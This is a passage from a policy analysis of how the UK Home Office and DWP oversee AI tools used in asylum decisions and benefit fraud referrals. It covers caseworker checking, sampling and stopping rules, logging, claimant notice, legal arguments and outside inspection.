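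Caseworkers won't do these checks if their targets leave no time for them. A ten-minute check makes a 49-minute review 20% longer, so targets based on the pilot's figures leave no room for it. The agency could instead allow 60 minutes per claim, which would save 12 minutes and leave 11 for checking.

The Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of its main asylum units was meeting its quality target. In the inspectors' survey that month, 84% of caseworkers said senior managers prioritised quantity and 2% said quality. Only 26% said they regularly met their own targets. Senior managers told the inspectors that quantity and quality mattered equally and that the targets were achievable, and a later time-and-motion study supported the increase. The 252 respondents may have been unhappier than colleagues who did not answer. But even if caseworkers are wrong about their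 managers, those who believe that only output counts are likely to skip checking the tool's output.

Caseworkers need the power to act as well as time. Faas and colleagues cite a theory that an overseer is effective only if she can intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in control of her own actions (not exhausted, for example) and wants to do the job properly. Training mainly helps her recognise problems. To give caseworkers the power to intervene, an agency should let them discard a summary without asking a supervisor and take longer over a complicated claim without falling behind on their targets.

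A caseworker's motivation depends partly on how the agency designs the job. Faas and colleagues use SMART, a model from organisational psychology in which good work is stimulating, lets people master it, gives them autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. Approving one sound summary after another is not very stimulating, and some of the graders in their study felt bored, tired or useless. One grader, who looked for students who would fail because of the AI's mistakes, had a better experience than the rest. An agency could therefore ask caseworkers "What in this interview could change the decision, and is it in the summary?" instead of "Is this summary accurate?" The first question also draws on their knowledge of asylum work, and they can answer it without understanding language models.

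### Who judges the case and who judges the tool

One group of graders wanted to separate finding errors from fixing them, and a similar division would suit casework. Caseworkers would judge the case, a specialist team would judge the tool, and a manager would decide whether to keep using it.

| | What they look at | What they need to know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | One claim | The casework, and a few rules about how the tool fails | Discard the output and report the fault |
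| Specialist team | Thousands of outputs | How the tool works, statistics and enough casework to recognise a material fact | Find the cause and test a repair |
| Manager responsible for decisions | Results from both | What the faults mean for claimants | Change targets, restrict the tool or switch it off |

Suppose the policy search tool gives a caseworker an answer saying that a single woman can safely move to another city, but leaves out the condition that she must have relatives there. The caseworker opens the full country note, sees the condition and decides the claim correctly. She can't know whether this was a one-off mistake, so she presses a button to report it. The specialist team finds 12 similar reports and discovers that the tool keeps retrieving a passage about single men. The manager then blocks questions on that topic until the team has tested a fix.

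Home Office specialists check a sample of the summaries, and caseworkers can report faults to an inbox. According to Illingworth, the inbox received only seven reports about summaries in four months, although the specialists failed 45 of the 203 they checked. Caseworkers either didn't notice most of the faults or didn't report them. A button next to the summary would make reporting easier, and a reply explaining what the team found would give caseworkers a reason to use it. Electronic Immigration Network reports that a minister confirmed in August 2026 that testing of the policy search tool had stopped, which leaves caseworkers as the main check on that tool's answers.

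The specialist team can't replace the caseworker's reading. If the team samples 2% of summaries, claimants in the other 98% of cases depend on their caseworker to notice a fault, and what the team learns will mostly help people whose claims come later. But only the team can see some problems, such as the Advances model's high referral rate for older people.

Somebody also has to be in charge of the quality of decisions. The inspectors struggled to find out who was accountable for it in asylum cases, because several teams shared the work and staff were unsure. Another team would add to the confusion unless it reported to one manager with the power to act on its findings.

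That manager can switch the tool off only if her staff can work without it. Switching off the summary tool would add about 383 hours of work for every 1,000 claims, which is hard to accept with a backlog. It would be harder still if caseworkers had forgotten how to review a transcript unaided, or had never learned. At the rate people were leaving, many of the Home Office's caseworkers a year after the tool's rollout will have joined since then. The agency could have each unit work without the tool for one week every quarter, which would keep caseworkers in practice and show the manager how much extra time she would need.

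## Monitoring a tool in live use

A manager who can switch a tool off needs figures to decide when to do so. Tests before launch can't supply all of them, because the claims, the caseworkers and the software keep changing. She therefore needs a monitoring plan that sets out what the agency will log, which outputs it will check, who will mark them, which results require action and who can suspend the tool. The Home Office's interview summary tool, ACS, shows why such a plan is needed. Its first live results were worse than its pilot results, and the Home Office kept using it.

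### The first four months of ACS

Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July 2026. According to Electronic Immigration Network, 22% failed the first review, which fits the 45 failures Illingworth reports. If the specialists picked the 203 at random, the true failure rate was probably between about 17% and 28%.

Open Rights Group criticises the Home Office for checking only 0.3% of summaries. The percentage matters less than it seems to, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size, not its share of the total. A random sample of 203 summaries would give almost the same margin of error whether the tool had written 7,000 or 700,000. How the specialists chose the summaries matters more, but this is not public. If they favoured long or difficult interviews, the 22% figure would be too high to represent all the tool's summaries.

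The 0.3% figure is based on the assumption that the Home Office processed about 70,000 cases in those months. That number looks too high, because the whole backlog of initial decisions was about 64,000 at the end of 2025 and, by Open Rights Group's own analysis, monthly decisions since April were 42% lower than a year earlier. If the tool did write 70,000 summaries, roughly 15,500 were faulty, with a plausible range of 12,000 to 20,000. If it wrote only 20,000, about 4,400 were faulty. The Home Office could settle this by publishing the number of summaries.

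Chance can't explain the gap between 22% and the pilot's 9%, but a stricter definition of failure might. In the second review, specialists failed 30 of 56 summaries, which Open Rights Group counts as 15% of the 203. However, only 45 summaries had failed the first review, so if the 56 came from the same 203, at least 11 of them had passed it. The final rate could be as low as 15% if the second review overruled the first, or as high as 37% if a summary counts as faulty when it fails either review.

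Monitoring should also check whether the tool delivers the benefit that the agency expected. ACS is supposed to save time, but Open Rights Group calculates that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. This doesn't prove that ACS slowed caseworkers down, because the average also rises when they clear old claims, and the department was losing staff quickly. Regular weeks without the tool would give the Home Office a fairer comparison, as well as keeping caseworkers in practice.

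### Sampling small groups

A random sample of 203 claims will include about six from a nationality that makes up 3% of claimants. If the tool's summaries fail for two of those six claims, the failure rate for that nationality could be anything from 4% to 78%. Even if all six summaries are good, the rate could still be high, since a tool that fails 39% of the time will produce six good summaries out of six about one time in 20.

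Stratified sampling solves this problem. The agency divides the summaries into groups and checks a set number from each, so that small groups get enough checks. In this invented month, one small nationality gets 60:

| Group | Summaries | Checked | Material faults | Fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One small nationality | 300 | 60 | 24 | 40% |
| Everyone else | 9,700 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Total | 10,000 | 260 | 44 | 10.9% |

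The agency has to weight each group by its real share of summaries, so the total rate is 10.9% (0.03 × 40 + 0.97 × 10) rather than 17% (44 out of 260). An agency that checked only at random would probably never notice the 40% rate in the smaller group.

The agency can't give every nationality 60 checks a month. It could rotate through the smaller ones or combine several months of results. It should also look separately at claims that passed from one caseworker to another, because the second may have read the summary first.

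At 90 minutes each, 260 checks take 390 hours. If ACS saves 23 minutes per claim, it saves about 3,800 hours on 10,000 claims, so the checks take up about a tenth of the time saved. Experienced caseworkers should do the marking, as in the tests before launch, and a second marker should repeat some of it. Otherwise, a change in the fault rate may only reflect a change of marker.

### What to log

In April 2026 the minister Alex Norris told MPs that the Home Office logs every question caseworkers ask "the tool" and can audit the logs. In the answer, published by Parallel Parliament, he also said that experts were still testing the policy search tool, APS, with the department's country policy team. Caseworkers could report problems to an inbox, and analysts planned further evaluations of ACS.

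This was a reasonable start, but testing of APS had stopped by August. The logs still exist, but they protect claimants only if someone reads them. Each month, an expert could pick 50 questions from them and check the answers against the country notes, without taking time from caseworkers.

A log of questions is also of little use for ACS, because caseworkers don't ask it any. For each summary, the agency needs to record:

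- the exact text that the caseworker saw, with the model version and prompt that produced it
- the language of the interview, the claimant's nationality and the grounds for the claim
- whether the caseworker conducted the interview herself
- when she opened the summary and the transcript, and when she wrote the decision
- the result of the claim and of any appeal

The agency can use these records to trace the people affected by a fault. If specialists discover that a prompt used for two weeks in June dropped events from the end of interviews, they can find every refusal that followed and reread the transcripts. Without the records, they can fix the prompt but can't help anyone already refused.

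The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to cover appeals. Asylum appeals in Britain take nearly a year, so an agency that deleted its logs after six months would often have lost the tool's summary before a judge heard the case. Agencies should keep the logs until the claim and any appeal are over.

Caseworkers' reports belong in the same record. DWP has a separate tool that searches the messages claimants send through their Universal Credit accounts for words and phrases that suggest urgent risk. It gives these weights and marks a message as urgent if the result passes a threshold. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) describes how the system records that the model applied the flag, and how staff can add their own flags for use in retraining. A similar flag for summaries could replace the Home Office's inbox, which received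 seven reports in four months. Even if ACS wrote only 20,000 summaries, that is about one report for every 630 faulty ones.

### Thresholds and stopping rules

The agency has to convert the limit it set before launch into a number of faults that requires action. For example, its assurance case might allow material faults in 5% of summaries. A random monthly sample of 200 would then contain ten faulty summaries on average, but will often contain 12 or 13 by chance. If the agency acts only when there are 17 or more, a tool that meets the 5% limit will trigger a false alarm in about 2% of months. A tool whose fault rate has doubled to 10% will trigger an alarm in about 80% of months, and will rarely go undetected for two months in a row.

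A set of rules for the summary tool could look like this:

| What the agency measures | Result that requires action | What the head of asylum decisions must do |
|---|---|---|
| Material faults in 200 random summaries | 17 or more in a month | Have specialists check every summary before caseworkers see it |
| Material faults in 200 random summaries | 17 or more two months running | Switch the tool off |
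| Faults in one language or nationality | Clearly above the limit over three months | Stop using summaries for that group |
| Decisions for which the caseworker reopened the transcript | Fewer than the share agreed at launch | Reduce caseloads, or switch the tool off |
| Wrongful refusals that a faulty summary contributed to | One | Review every claim with the same fault |
| The monthly marking itself | More than 30 days late | Switch the tool off until it is done |

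Without the last rule, an agency could keep a bad tool running by falling behind on the marking, because a tool can't fail a check that hasn't been done.

The head of the specialist team should be able to pause the tool for a few days without asking permission, because the head of asylum decisions will be reluctant to pause it while there is a backlog. The head of asylum decisions and the independent reviewer should both have to agree before it is restarted.

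The Home Office has not published any such limit for ACS, so a failure rate of 22% did not oblige anyone to act. Open Rights Group wants the department to suspend both asylum tools. Whether that is right for ACS depends on how many of the 45 failures were material, which outsiders can't tell. But until the Home Office had worked that out, it should at least have gone back to checking every summary before a caseworker saw it, as it did in the pilot.

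DWP's experience also suggests that measuring a problem isn't enough to fix it. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the department was analysing the fairness of its fraud detection every week because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants. DWP's 2025 assessment then found that the Advances model was still referring older people far too often. This may be because no particular result in the weekly analysis required anyone to act.

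Civil Service World's *What can departments learn from DfT’s encouraging progress on innovation?* argues that departments which state how much risk they will accept can back bold projects and quickly stop those that aren't working. However, agencies sometimes treat stopping rules as a lack of confidence in the project.

### Control referrals and the claim of "around 3 times"

Random checks, in the form of control referrals, are just as important for a referral model. Suppose 12% of the requests a model flags are fraudulent one year and 8% the next. Either the model has become worse or there is less fraud to find. If the share of fraud in a random control group has also fallen, from 4% to 2.7%, the model still finds fraud at three times the rate of random selection. If the control group is still at 4%, the model now finds fraud at only twice that rate, probably because fraudsters have learned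 what it flags.

Controls can also be used to check the employees who review the requests. DWP's reviewers don't know which requests are controls, so a second employee could recheck a sample of refusals from both groups to find out how often the first reviewer was wrong. However, controls delay genuine claimants. In the example, 100 controls from the whole pool would find four frauds and delay about 96 people who had done nothing wrong.

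DWP says its Advances model is "around 3 times more effective" than a control group, which it describes as a "stratified random sample". A stratified sample needs weighting, which raises a question about how DWP calculated the figure. The example from the start shows how much difference weighting makes. The model flags 100 of 1,000 requests, and fraud turns up in 12% of the flagged requests and 3.1% of the others.

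If DWP took half its controls from the high-risk requests and half from the rest, fraud would turn up in about 7.6% of them. The model's 12% is only 1.6 times that. In fact, an unweighted comparison with such a sample can never give a ratio above 2:

ratio = h ÷ ((h + l) ÷ 2) = 2h ÷ (h + l)

where h is the share of high-risk requests that are fraudulent and l is the share of low-risk ones. Even if l is zero, the ratio is exactly 2, because half the control group is as risky as the requests the model flags. For an unweighted ratio of 3, no more than a third of the controls could be high-risk.

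Weighting changes the result. High-risk requests are 10% of the total in the example, so the fraud rate across all requests is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 3.1%, or about 4%, and the model is three times better. DWP may well have weighted its results this way. It may also have stratified the sample by something other than risk, such as the type of claim. DWP's public record doesn't include which groups it used, how it weighted them or how many controls there were.

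The number of controls matters because fraud is rare. If 120 of 1,000 flagged requests and 20 of 500 random controls are fraudulent, the observed fraud rate is three times as high among flagged requests, but the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.9 to 4.8. DWP could publish the counts without revealing anything about how the model chooses requests.

### Savings and retraining

The model has saved at most £5 million over three years, or about £700 for each refused request. Trendall reports that DWP did not clarify whether the savings exceeded the tool's cost. The refusals were equivalent to less than 0.2% of applications a year.

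Some of the saving may not be real. An advance is a loan that the claimant repays from later benefit payments, so refusing a genuine request saves almost nothing. If DWP counts the full value of every refused request and a fifth of the refusals were wrong, the true saving is no more than £4 million.

DWP argues that its controls as a whole have indirectly prevented much more fraud. It estimates that fraud in advances fell from £20–85 million in 2021–22 to £0–60 million in 2024–25. But these ranges overlap, so fraud might not have fallen, and the estimates don't separate the model's effect from that of DWP's other controls.

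Broader figures are even less useful for judging one tool. In its October 2026 reply about AI referrals, published by UK Parliament, DWP pointed out that benefit fraud had fallen from a peak of 3.0% to 2.2%, but thousands of counter-fraud staff and several large programmes affect that rate.

In July 2025 DWP promised to retrain the model and then repeat its fairness analysis, because the model was not working as well as expected for some age groups. By the following April, the details were due to appear in an "effectiveness assessment". DWP sent that assessment to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee with the *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July. The committee published it on 3 September, more than 13 months after the promise.

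To check whether retraining has worked, DWP needs to compare how many genuine requests the old and new models stop in each group of claimants, using live requests. A higher effectiveness figure would not be enough, because the ratio could rise from 3 to 3.5 if the model got better at finding fraud among young claimants but still stopped just as many genuine requests from people in their sixties.

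An agency also has to decide what to do while it waits for the new model. DWP kept the old one running, but it could have raised the score needed for a referral. That would have stopped fewer genuine requests in every age group but let some more fraud through. Since the model's direct savings were small, this precaution would have cost fairly little.

### The live test of a model for benefit reviews

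IBTimes UK reported in November 2026 that DWP was testing a model to choose claims for Targeted Case Reviews. More is at stake in this test than with advances, because DWP expects the reviews to save £13.6 billion by March 2030, according to the National Audit Office press release *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*.

The same release shows why savings alone are a poor measure of success. The reviews had saved 11% more than DWP expected, but a smaller share of the reviewed claims were incorrect than it had expected. For example, if DWP had expected 1,000 reviews to find 250 incorrect claims worth £1,000 each, but they found 200 worth about £1,390 each, the savings would be 11% higher than expected. However, 50 more people with correct claims would have been reviewed.

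DWP already selects claims partly by simple rules and partly at random, so it could test the model fairly. It could put claims chosen by the model, by the rules and at random into the same queue, without telling reviewers how each was chosen. If reviewers find errors in 15% of the claims chosen by the rules, about 900 reviews of each kind would be enough to tell whether the rate is 20% for claims chosen by the model. DWP could also use the random claims to show how common errors are in each group of claimants, which it has never been able to do for advances.

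The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that the reviews are also meant to find people whom DWP pays too little. A model trained only on past overpayments will tend to miss them. DWP should therefore count the underpayments it finds as successes too, and report them separately.

The NAO report *DWP's approach to innovation* (October 2026) examined how DWP handles risk and evaluates new ideas. It concluded that DWP had many of the right foundations, including different approaches to risk for different projects and a habit of piloting ideas before expanding them. But it found that DWP applied good practice inconsistently and had more to do before staff felt confident to try new things "within clear boundaries".

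That is moderately good news, although the NAO based it on six examples from across the department and did not assess the review model. One example was using AI to produce staff training materials. A trainer can correct mistakes in those, whereas a bad referral model puts thousands of people through a review. DWP's limits for the review model should therefore be much tighter, and it should publish them before the test ends.

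DWP's method of piloting and refining can also mix results from different versions of a model. If developers adjust the model every fortnight, a six-month test will cover a dozen versions, most of which DWP will no longer be using by the end. The team should adjust the model first, then leave it unchanged while collecting the figures that will decide whether to expand it.

### Override rates, appeals and complaints

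Agencies like to monitor the override rate because software can count it automatically. But the same override rate can describe a safe arrangement or a dangerous one:

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that are faulty | 20% | 5% |
| Faulty outputs that caseworkers reject | 40% | 90% |
| Sound outputs that caseworkers reject | 5% | 8% |
| Override rate | 12% | 12% |
| Faulty outputs accepted, per 1,000 | 120 | 5 |

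Caseworkers in both agencies reject about 12% of outputs, but those in agency A accept 24 times as many faulty ones as those in the other agency. A change in the rejection rate over time is just as ambiguous. If it drops from 12% to 6%, the tool may have improved or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. The agency can tell which only by reviewing a random sample of the outputs that caseworkers accepted and some they rejected.

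Override rates are useful for deciding where to investigate. If one unit rejects 2% of outputs and a unit with similar claims rejects 12%, a manager should find out why before deciding which is right. ACS may have no overrides to count, because a caseworker who distrusts a summary can ignore it and read the transcript. To count these cases, the agency would have to add a button for discarding a summary.

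Appeal results come too late to give early warning of a fault. An appeal takes nearly 50 weeks, so a fault that started with the April 2026 rollout would mostly show up in tribunal results in 2027. Appeals also leave out everyone who was wrongly refused and gave up, and everyone who was wrongly granted asylum. A successful appeal doesn't necessarily mean the summary was faulty, because the claimant may have won on new evidence. The agency can learn more from appeals by comparing the judge's reasons with the summary. For example, if the judge relied on a police visit that the summary omitted, a specialist should look for the same omission in other claims.

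DWP has no separate appeal process for the Advances model, so it can't identify the model's mistakes from appeal figures unless it links them to its referral records. Refused claimants can also ask again, and DWP could count how many got an advance on a second request soon after a refusal. Some will have succeeded because they found a missing document or met a more lenient employee, but a rise in the number would be an early sign of wrongful refusals.

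Unlike override rates, complaints give detailed evidence of individual faults but almost none of how common faults are. Norris confirmed that the Home Office gives asylum claimants no details of its tools. Claimants can hardly complain about a summary they don't know exists, so a lack of complaints is not reassuring. A sudden increase may only reflect newspaper coverage of the tool. Still, three complaints about the same kind of mistake are a good reason to search the logs for other cases of it.

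### Changing the model or the prompt

No supplier keeps a model available forever. When the Home Office replaces GPT-4o, its old test results will no longer apply, even if the new model is better. An invented example shows why. Caseworkers catch 75% of inventions but only 20% of omissions:

| Per 1,000 summaries | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions | 60 | 20 |
| Omissions | 40 | 60 |
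| Total faults | 100 | 80 |
| Faults that caseworkers miss | 47 | 53 |

The new model makes a fifth fewer mistakes, but caseworkers miss more of them because it makes more of the kind that is hard to notice. An agency that tested only the software would approve the change. The agency also needs to repeat the test with caseworkers and update any training that taught them to look for the old model's mistakes.

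DWP's online medical matching tool had handled more than 780,000 cases since July 2020, and DWP says that switching it to a newer language model raised its accuracy to 87%. Novara Media doubts this figure in *How Labour Is Using Biased AI to Determine Benefit Claims* because DWP measured it on only 360 cases. If those cases were chosen at random, the sample is large enough to put overall accuracy between about 83% and 91%, but too small to show whether the new model is worse at rare conditions. The 87% would also be much more informative if DWP had run the old model on the same cases.

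The best way to start testing a new model is to run it and the old one on the same cases. Experts can compare the two models' summaries of several hundred closed interviews and read every case where only the new summary has a fault. The new model can then summarise live interviews for a few weeks without caseworkers seeing the results. If it passes, one or two units can start using it while the rest keep the old one.

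A change to the prompt needs the same caution. Even a seemingly harmless instruction to write shorter summaries makes the model leave something out. For a small change, the agency should still rerun the reference set and have experts read the differences, but it could repeat the full trial with caseworkers only if new kinds of fault appear.

The agency also needs to record each version's results separately. If the old model had a fault rate of 4% and the new one has 12%, the combined rate for a month in which each wrote half the summaries will be 8%, and a quarterly average may hide the change completely. Specialists should check more summaries than usual for the first few weeks after a switch. The contract should require the supplier to keep the old version running during that time, so that the manager can go back to it without leaving caseworkers with no tool.

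## Notice to claimants, correction of decisions and outside inspection

A claimant knows what happened to her, so she can catch errors in a summary that a specialist checking it against the transcript would miss. If the interpreter translated "cousin" as "brother", the summary will match the transcript, and she may be the only person who knows that both are wrong. Outsiders can also notice faults that agency staff miss. For example, a lawyer with 40 clients from one country may see that several refusal letters ignore the same kind of fact. To find such faults, claimants and lawyers need to know about the tool and see what it wrote.

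### What the Home Office tells asylum claimants

The Home Office does not tell asylum claimants that AI summarised their interview. In a freedom of information reply, it said this is because the summary tool, ACS, is an additional aid and "does not replace or negate the requirement" for the caseworker to review the full transcript. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion published in March 2026, quotes the reply.

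In an April answer to an MP, published by Parallel Parliament, the minister Alex Norris said that adding AI had not changed the department's practice of giving claimants no details of its processes. The MP had also asked how the department deals with errors, and Norris mentioned quality control and feedback but nothing a claimant could use.

Illingworth points out that claimants can correct the transcript of their interview but are not allowed to see the summary of it. The woman whose brother the police visited can correct page 31 of her transcript, but she will not know that the summary omits the visit.

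The Home Office has some grounds for its position, because caseworkers don't normally show claimants their own notes and few people would call that unfair. But a caseworker who takes notes has read the evidence and chosen what to leave out. Neither the caseworker nor the claimant chooses what an AI summary leaves out, and the claimant is more likely to notice if something important is missing.

### The legal opinion

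The barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson wrote the opinion for Open Rights Group. They start from the rule that a caseworker must consider everything material to an asylum claim, including any fact the tools leave out.

The barristers' first argument is about what the Home Office should have found out before it adopted the tools. Under English law, a public body must gather enough information to make a rational decision. Lawyers call this the Tameside duty, after a 1976 case. The barristers think the duty is especially demanding for asylum. They say the department should measure both tools' errors, their effect on decisions and any bias, consider whether something other than AI would save as much time, and keep monitoring all of this after launch.

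The barristers then consider individual refusals. If a caseworker relies on a summary that omits the police visit, she has failed to consider relevant evidence, and a court could set her decision aside. But they accept that "no issue would arise" if she uses the summary only as an aid and properly considers the whole transcript. The Home Office says caseworkers use summaries this way, so the argument depends on whether they do.

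The fairness argument does not depend on whether a particular caseworker read the transcript. The barristers believe that claimants have a common law right to know that AI is being used and how, and to receive the summary. They consider the department's silence "likely to be unlawful". In one case they cite, from 2008, the Court of Appeal ruled that the body that assesses medicines for the health service had to give a drug company a working copy of its economic model. A court would have to extend that reasoning to a summary that the caseworker may hardly have used.

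Data protection law gives claimants more specific rights. An asylum summary contains personal data, often about religion or politics. The department must explain why it is processing this data and keep it accurate, and the claimant can ask for a copy and have mistakes corrected. She can also ask the department to add missing information, which matters because omissions are hard for caseworkers to notice. An exemption applies where these rights would prejudice immigration control, but the barristers can't see how it could cover these summaries. A lawyer who knows about ACS could test this now by requesting a client's summary.

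The argument from public bodies' equality duty is more tentative. The Home Office assessed the pilots' effects on different groups, but in July 2025 it refused to publish the result because the tools were at an early stage. Both tools are now in full use, and Illingworth reports that the equality assessments are still unpublished. The barristers conclude only that they "cannot be satisfied" that the department has met its duty. The department may have done a good assessment and kept it private.

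Campaigners have sometimes overstated the opinion. Alsherif and Deen say it concludes that the tools are likely to be unlawful, but the barristers accept that the Home Office can lawfully use AI to help with asylum decisions if it has proper safeguards. Alsherif and Deen also report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the government's AI Playbook, but the barristers doubt that it has a legal duty to follow the Playbook as a whole.

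No court appears to have ruled on these arguments. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims*, Open Rights Group believes the opinion "opens the way to legal challenges". But a claimant who doesn't know AI summarised her interview is unlikely to bring one.

### Letting claimants check the tool's work

Before it decides a claim, the Home Office could send the claimant the summary along with the interview record. It should ask claimants in their own language whether anything important is missing or wrong. Many would need an interpreter, but a short summary takes far less time to go through than a 50-page transcript.

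The caseworker would then compare any correction with the transcript. If the April police visit is in the transcript, the summary is wrong. If it isn't, the claimant may be correcting the interpreter or giving new evidence, and the caseworker should deal with it in the usual way. The caseworker should not treat a complaint about the summary as a change of story. For example, a claimant who said "I think it was March" is being consistent if she objects to a summary that says "3 March".

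This check would catch only some of the errors. Suppose caseworkers miss serious errors in 90 of every 1,000 summaries. If 60% of claimants check their summaries and those who do spot half of the errors, they would catch 27 of the 90. Claimants with lawyers would probably reply more often, so the agency should not treat silence as approval. It should also not let caseworkers skip the transcript because the claimant has seen the summary.

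Claimants can't check the policy search tool in the same way, because few of them know what the country notes contain. Their lawyers can if the refusal letter cites the exact document and paragraph. In July 2026 a judge found that key evidence the Home Office had cited against a Moroccan woman and her child did not exist, according to The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use after fake evidence cited*. The judge suspected that AI had invented it, but it is not known whether either asylum tool was involved. A lawyer can discover that a cited document doesn't exist by looking for it, but can't detect in this way that a letter has left out the police visit.

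Notice has to work differently for DWP's Advances model, because telling people immediately that it has flagged them could help fraudsters learn what triggers it. But DWP could tell every applicant that software helps choose which requests staff check, and tell refused claimants afterwards if the model selected their request. DWP's computer system would have to add this to the refusal letter, because the staff who review requests don't know which ones the model selected.

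### Finding and reopening affected decisions

When a claimant reports a fault, the agency should correct her case and then look for other cases with the same fault. Suppose her report exposes the faulty June prompt from the monitoring example, which left events in the last ten pages of interviews out of the summaries. The agency finds from its logs that caseworkers used these summaries in 1,200 claims and refused 700 of them.

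The agency should immediately stop any removals of those 700 people from the country, and tell them and their lawyers about the fault. A caseworker who had no part in the original decision should then compare the last ten pages of each transcript with the refusal letter. At 20 minutes per claim, this takes about 233 hours. If 50 of the letters ignore a material fact, the agency should withdraw those 50 refusals and decide the claims again, even if the claimants haven't appealed.

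Scattered faults take much longer to trace. If summaries omit facts from anywhere in the interview, somebody has to reread every transcript. Rereading the transcripts for 5,000 refusals, at 72 minutes each, would take 6,000 hours, more than the tool would save on 15,000 claims. The agency could start with refusals where the logs show that the caseworker did not conduct the interview or did not reopen the transcript. Alsherif and Deen call for remedies for affected claimants but do not explain how the Home Office should identify those claimants.

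DWP has much less time to correct a wrongly refused advance, because the claimant needs the money before her first regular payment. Reopening the decision six months later would be almost pointless, although DWP could compensate her for costs such as interest on a loan. It would do better to recheck a sample of refusals within a day or two, while it can still pay the advance.

### Why few appeals do not mean few errors

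Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims and 1,000 of those refusals are wrong. If 40% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and half of them win, there will be 200 successful appeals. That is 2% of refusals, while the actual error rate is 10%. If appealing then becomes harder, so that only 10% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and half of them still win, successful appeals fall to 50, though the agency is making just as many mistakes.

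Checking a sample of decisions better shows how common mistakes are. The National Audit Office reported that 42% of sampled asylum decisions in the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors", according to the Asylum Information Database. Many of these errors may not have changed the result. The figure also predates the full rollout of both tools, so they are not the main cause.

### What outside inspectors could see

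Several bodies outside DWP and the Home Office have examined their tools or could do so, but they have had very different access.

| Form of scrutiny | What the outsider can see | What the public has learned |
|---|---|---|
| UK algorithm register | What the department chooses to enter | A partial description of the Advances model, and nothing about the two asylum tools |
| Monitor of EU citizens' rights | Classified data, on a visit to DWP | That nationality is not a risk factor in the model |
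| Parliamentary committee | DWP's letters and evidence from others | What the model has saved and how many flagged requests staff refused |
| Borders inspector | Staff, casework and internal results | That one asylum tool had "varied" reliability |
| Canada's impact assessments | The department's own answers | Those answers and the resulting score |

The UK register, formally the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, had 125 entries by April 2026, all but nine of them added since the start of 2025, according to Trendall. In the entry for the Advances model, DWP withholds information in 17 fields, including how much data the model uses, how DWP collects and stores it, and who shares it. DWP cites the crime-prevention exemption in freedom of information law. A person who disputes the use of that exemption in a freedom of information reply can complain to the regulator, but the register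 has no such route. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project says departments therefore risk "marking their own homework".

A department can also leave a tool off the register. According to Bot Mutiny, the Public Law Project has found 11 high-risk AI systems in use across government that are not on the register, including both asylum tools.

IMA, the monitor of EU citizens' rights, had much better access but could publish very little. Its August 2026 decision drew on classified data from discussions that included a visit to DWP, and IMA could give only a "high-level reference" to the assurances it received. Readers don't know how many cases it examined or whether it ran its own tests, so they can't judge whether its checks would have found a problem. IMA also relied partly on other sources, including DWP's incomplete register entry, and considered only people with rights under the post-Brexit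 agreements. The assurance still has some value because DWP would be taking a serious risk if it misled an official monitor.

Parliament's Public Accounts Committee obtained the first public figures on the model's savings, in a letter from DWP's top civil servant. Committees can question senior officials in public, which encourages departments to answer, but they seldom examine individual cases. Individual MPs have less power. Bell Ribeiro-Addy and Carla Denyer sent ministers eleven written questions and two letters about the asylum tools for an investigation by Open Rights Group. Some of the answers were contradictory, which showed that the Home Office's account needed independent checking.

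The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration is better placed to do that, because inspectors can talk to caseworkers and compare their decisions with the files. In 2025, inspectors found that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the asylum tools "were varied". Bot Mutiny reports that the inspector has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, but won't confirm an inspection until the plan is published. According to the same article, OpenAI will retire GPT-4 in January. If that includes the version that ACS uses, inspectors won't be able to rerun it and will need the summaries the Home Office saved.

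An inspection should include a random sample of closed claims, with the transcript, the summary and the decision for each. Alsherif and Deen suggest that the Independent Advisory Group on Country Information should also examine the policy search tool. That is a good idea, because these experts could judge whether an answer leaves out an important part of a country note.

Canada routinely publishes more. Its immigration department has released completed impact questionnaires for several tools, including one that sorts applications for temporary visas from abroad. That tool can approve routine applicants' eligibility, but only an officer can refuse an application. Readers can see what the tool does, what data it uses and how the department scored its impact. However, many of the answers are only yes or no, so an applicant may learn that the department has a process for testing bias but not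 what the tests found.

### What a court did in South Africa

A court can go further than an inspector by striking down the rules that a tool applies. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), an article by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes how a court did this with South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant. The grant pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with no income. The government estimated the target group at about 18.3 million people.

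From April 2022, people could apply only online, and in many cases the result of an automated check was final. The system checked applicants' bank accounts and government databases, and could treat any deposit as income, even a loan or money held for somebody else. Refused applicants could appeal only online too. The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million when the grant began to 5.6 million in 2022. This fall was a good reason to investigate, although it doesn't by itself prove that the system wrongly refused ten million people.

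The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, started a court case in July 2023, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants joined it. In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the automated checks. The ruling applied to the rules for everybody, whereas an individual appeal might have persuaded officials to ignore one person's loan.

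The government appealed, and the ruling could still be overturned. The Supreme Court of Appeal set the hearing for 25 August 2026, more than three years after the case began. Such a long case does little to help people who needed the grant in 2022.

The case is only a partial guide for Britain, where caseworkers make the final decision and the government would argue that they correct the software's mistakes. The South African campaigners could also read the rules they challenged, which were in published regulations. A claimant refused an advance in Britain can't challenge a rule about bank deposits, or anything else in the model, if she doesn't know it is there.

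### Secrecy, fraud and confidential audits

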